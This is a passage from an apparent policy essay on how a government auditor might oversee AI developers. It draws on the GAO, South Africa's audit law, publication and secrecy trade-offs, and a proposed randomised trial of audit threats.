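These figures show that people often act on GAO's advice, but not how much they would have done without it. For example, GAO lists among its successes a 2025 law that limits how states use taxes to fund their share of Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. The law is forecast to save $191 billion over ten years. GAO's work informed it, but Congress had its own reasons to cut Medicaid spending and might have passed the limits anyway.

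The percentages have other weaknesses. A recommendation to correct a form counts as much as one to rewrite banking law, and an auditor can raise its score by recommending things that agencies already plan to do. GAO checks documents before it closes a recommendation, but it relies mainly on agency staff to learn what the agency has done. Dollar figures, on the other hand, can understate GAO's effect, because GAO notes that many benefits, such as better national security, have no credible dollar value.

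Outsiders can trust GAO's count as a record of advice taken, but it is a much weaker measure of GAO's effect than the Indonesian or Brazilian studies, which had a comparison group. Readers would need to treat an AI auditor's annual report with the same caution, particularly if the auditor claimed to have prevented disasters.

### South Africa's stronger auditor

South Africa decided that recommendations were not enough after many officials ignored faults that its Auditor-General had reported year after year. The Public Audit Amendment Act of 2018, in force since April 2019, gave the office power to act on a "material irregularity". A material irregularity is a breach of the law, fraud, theft or breach of duty that causes, or is likely to cause, a serious financial loss, the loss of an important public resource, or substantial harm to a public body or the public.

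The Auditor-General first notifies the official in charge of the institution's finances, who then has a chance to act. If the response is inadequate, the office can make specific recommendations with a deadline, or refer the case to an investigating body. If the official ignores the recommendations, the office must order a remedy. As a last resort, it can issue a certificate of debt, which makes the official personally liable for the loss.

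The office has reported that in about four-fifths of cases nobody was dealing with the problem until it sent the first notice. It credits the process with recovering or preventing losses of several billion rand. Some cases involved pollution from failing sewage works, so the law covers physical harm as well as financial loss. The office did not use its strongest power, issuing a certificate of debt, in the first five years.

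A credible threat at the end of the process seems to have made the early notices harder to ignore. But the auditor again counted the benefits itself, and there is no comparison group of institutions that the law doesn't cover.

The United States could copy only part of this. Under *Bowsher v. Synar*, Congress could not let GAO order a developer to repair a model. Congress could let GAO tell the developer about a fault, set a date for a second audit, and refer the fault, if it is still unrepaired, to an agency that can order a repair.

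### Investors, customers and courts instead of voters

AI developers don't stand for election, so an audit would have to work through other people who can hurt or help them.

Investors could sell their shares or sue if an audit showed that a company had misled them. But they care mainly about profit, and some findings that raise safety concerns also show that a model is more capable. A finding that a model is unusually skilled at breaking into computers might even attract investors. A customer such as a bank might also leave a developer that lied about its security, unless the developer's model was much better than its rivals'.

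Insurers have a more direct interest because they pay for some of the damage, and they could respond to a poor audit result by raising a developer's premium or ending its cover. This would do little to restrain a developer whose insurance already excludes harm from AI.

Legislators can call a chief executive to a hearing within weeks, but passing a new law takes much longer. As of early 2026, Congress had not acted on the banking triggers GAO recommended in 2011.

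Court action is probably the closest equivalent to what worked in Brazil. Under California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, an auditor who found that a published claim contradicted the test logs could send the evidence to the state's Attorney General. The auditor would need no power to fine anyone, and the developer would know that it could be taken to court for a false claim. A law that requires an audit but doesn't punish false claims would probably achieve less.

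Developers sometimes act on findings without being compelled to. OpenAI, for example, says it acted on faults that testers found in its monitoring system. But it had invited the testers in and had every reason to repair the faults. It is less clear how a developer would respond to a finding that could delay a profitable model by six months.

An audit after the event can't undo the worst AI failures, but the prospect of one may change behaviour beforehand, as it did in the Indonesian villages. Deterrence has little effect on people who don't know they are making a mistake, so it might stop a developer from hiding a bad result but would not help a team notice a dangerous ability that its tests had missed. The threat of damages is also too small where the possible harm is greatest, because no court can collect more than a company owns. A supervisor's power to stop a release matters most in these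 cases.

### Findings that stay secret

Most of these pressures depend on publication, which AI developers and governments will often have good reason to resist. A report that explains how to bypass a model's safeguards would help attackers. Some findings will contain trade secrets or classified material. GAO sends its classified reports only to people who have clearance and need to read them.

A secret report can still reach a congressional committee or a prosecutor, but it can't influence customers or most investors, and other developers can't learn from it. The Brazilian evidence suggests that the lost effect on other developers could be large, since audits there deterred neighbouring mayors only where local media could spread the news.

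Even a confidential report would put some pressure on a company's staff. Gerardino and colleagues surveyed 213 Chilean procurement officers, who thought formal penalties were fairly rare. Even so, 73 per cent considered the overall consequences of a detected fault at least as bad as losing 5 per cent of the next year's income. They worried about their careers, reputation and self-respect. Engineers might feel the same about a critical report that only their managers read. However, the Chilean comptroller publishes its final reports, so the survey doesn't show how much the officers would worry if the reports were kept secret.

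As with trade secrets, an auditor can often publish its conclusion without the dangerous detail. It could also say how serious the fault is and whether the developer has fixed it. If even that would help an attacker, the auditor could wait for the fix, up to a fixed limit of perhaps 90 days, as security researchers often do with software flaws. It should also publish the number of findings it is withholding, so that readers don't mistake silence for a clean report. As under the Lima Declaration, the auditor should make these decisions itself, within limits set for state secrets.

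### Testing the threat of an audit

AI oversight could produce evidence like Olken's by adapting the randomised trial of who pays the auditor. Before developers publish their safety claims for the year, about 100 in all, the auditor would randomly choose half and tell the developers that it will certainly audit those claims and that each of the others has a 4 per cent chance of being audited. If far fewer claims in the first group failed a later recheck, the threat of an audit would have changed behaviour.

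One hundred claims might not be enough. Suppose that 28 per cent of claims failed when the risk of an audit was low and 19 per cent failed when an audit was certain, a difference about as large as the one in Indonesia. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, the auditor would need roughly 340 claims in each group, or about seven years of data. It could get an answer sooner by checking individual test records, which number in the thousands, though records from the same team tend to share faults. A developer that knew some of its claims would be audited might also take more care with the rest, which would hide part of the effect. Olken reduced a similar risk by giving every study village in a subdistrict the same treatment.

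The auditor could test publicity in the same trial. It would publish a random half of the minor findings immediately and show the rest only to the developer and a legislative committee for six months. If developers fixed the published faults faster, the difference would show how much publication adds. The auditor should exclude dangerous faults from this test, because it should not delay warnings about them for an experiment.

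Throughout, the auditor should count how many safety tests each developer runs and how many precise claims it makes. If both numbers fell after audits began, developers would be avoiding the auditor as Chilean officials did, and a lower rate of false claims would be much less reassuring.
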